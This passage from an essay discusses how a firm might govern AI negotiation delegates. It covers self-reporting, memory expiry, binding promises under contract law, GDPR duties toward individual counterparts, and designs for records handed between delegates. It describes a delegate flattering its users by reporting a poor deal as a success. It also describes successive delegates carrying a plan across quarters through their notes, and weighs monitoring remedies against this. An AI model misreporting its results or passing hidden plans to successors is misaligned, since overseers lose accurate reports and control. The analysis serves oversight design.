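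These checks matter because a delegate may describe its own work too kindly. Drexler's 2025 article warns that developers select AI systems for pleasing people, which can do harm even if the systems have no aims of their own. A delegate that learned to please its users might report a poor deal at 96 as a hard-won success. The firm could also send the supplier a list of both sides' promises and ask for corrections, so that neither side could as easily drop one quietly.

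Expiry dates should depend on what an entry is for. If the supplier's floor has a 15% chance of rising above the old price in any quarter, and never falls back, the chance that a price from $k$ quarters ago still gives a valid upper limit is

$$(1-0.15)^k,$$

or about 52% after a year. A new delegate should treat a price that old as a starting point for questions. A promise doesn't become less reliable in this way, so deleting it on a fixed date could cause the firm to break its word by accident.

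### Promises that bind the firm

A contract lets a commitment outlast the delegate that negotiated it. When an authorised agent makes a contract for a principal, ordinary agency law binds the principal to it, even if the agent leaves the next day. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that almost every US state has adopted, lets electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms.

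The firm could therefore write the shortage promise into the contract. If the supplier delivered only 400 of the 1,000 seals in a shortage, it would owe 17 for each of the missing 600, or 10,200. That would cover the firm's extra cost and cancel the supplier's gain from selling to a stranded buyer, so keeping the promise would no longer depend on the supplier caring about future business.

Many useful promises are too vague for this, such as a promise to be flexible if costs change. Contracts also often state that they are the entire agreement, which could leave a promise in the delegate's messages without legal force. But a promise that the firm had forbidden its delegate to make may still bind the firm, if the firm led the supplier to believe that the delegate had the authority to make it. The firm should therefore tell the supplier what the delegate may promise, and search each transcript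 for commitments before closing the session.

### When the counterpart is a private person

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation protects people, not companies, so it mostly doesn't cover the seal supplier's prices. But a note that a named sales manager makes concessions on Friday afternoons is personal data, and so is almost everything in the firm's file on a self-employed repairer it hires every quarter.

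Article 5 of the regulation requires the firm to collect such data for a stated purpose and to keep only what is "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". The data must be accurate, and the firm may not keep them in a form that identifies the repairer for longer than the purpose requires. Recording expiry dates and sources would help the firm meet these duties, but keeping a delegate's free-text impressions would make that harder.

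The firm also needs a legal basis for each use and must tell the repairer what it does with his data. Its contract with him will usually justify keeping prices and invoices. Keeping an estimate of the lowest fee he would accept would more likely rest on the firm's "legitimate interests". He could then object, and the firm would have to stop unless it had compelling grounds or needed the data for a legal claim.

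Under Articles 15 to 17, the repairer can ask for a copy of his data, have errors corrected and in some cases have the data erased. The firm might therefore have to show him its estimate of his lowest fee, although the regulation allows some protection for trade secrets. The firm can refuse to erase some data, such as an invoice that tax law requires it to keep.

Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. If the delegate's decision to drop the repairer has such an effect, the firm may rely on it only in limited cases, such as when a contract makes it necessary or the repairer has explicitly consented. Even then, he can ask for a human to step in and can contest the decision.

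A private individual who uses a delegate for purely personal business, such as selling a used car, is exempt, but the company that supplies the delegate is not.

### When the notes become the agent

The hardest objection to this design is that a plan may continue even after the delegate is replaced. Suppose each quarter's delegate writes forty pages for its successor, which runs on the same model, and one page includes the advice "Go easy on price this time, because they will repay us in autumn." A successor that follows this advice carries out a plan that spans two quarters, even though each delegate's own goal covers only one and the firm deletes the old delegate every quarter.

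Recent work on AI agents supports this worry. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents in which the parts outside the trained model are more than notebook-like aids and can include memory and action selection. *The Artificial Self* argues that an AI's identity can be coherently defined in several ways, for example as one running instance, a model or a persona. If the notes preserve the persona and its plans, replacing the instance changes little. Drexler himself warns in his 2019 report that linked services could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and that no clear line separates agents from other systems.

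Fixed fields are the strictest remedy. Suppose the record for each session has room for a whole-number price from 51 to 150, three yes-or-no answers and a rating from 1 to 5. That allows

$$100 \times 2^3 \times 5 = 4{,}000$$

different records, or about 12 bits of information. A page of ordinary English holds thousands of bits. Twelve bits leave little room for a plan, and a delegate has even less control over them if other departments fill in the fields. A firm could go further and keep only a trust score. But fields lose the reasons behind events. A "no" under "delivered on time" doesn't distinguish a careless supplier from one whose plant flooded, and no small set of fields could explain what two companies mean by sharing costs fairly.

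Human review allows a richer record but takes time. A company with 2,000 suppliers and four sessions a year with each would need over 1,300 hours a year to spend ten minutes reviewing the file for each session. Reviewers would also miss some harmful advice, because a sentence about going easy on price can look like ordinary commercial judgement. The company could review every file for its largest suppliers and a random sample of the rest.

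A length limit takes little effort to set and makes review easier, but it offers little protection by itself. Fish and colleagues found that a single sentence can change an agent's next price. Under a strict limit, a delegate may also cut the source of a claim before the claim itself, so that the supplier's statement about freight would be recorded as fact.

A firm could combine these measures by giving the delegate fixed fields and keeping full transcripts in an archive the delegate can't open. If the supplier mentions a freight agreement, the delegate could ask whether one exists, and a person or a different model would reply with the relevant passage and its date. The delegate would get the detail it needs without reading its predecessors' advice. This would slow the negotiation somewhat, and a delegate that doesn't know about last year's flood wouldn't think to ask about it.

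Much of this is still a proposal. Companies do deploy frozen models and improve them centrally, and Renting compared programs that kept their files with the same programs after those files were wiped. The record described here, with its sources, expiry dates and separate writers, has not been tested in a comparable way. A useful experiment would test the same model in all three designs against suppliers that keep their own files. It would raise the suppliers' costs once and plant one false claim. A fourth group of delegates, allowed to write anything to their successors, would show whether long notes make fresh delegates behave like a persistent one.
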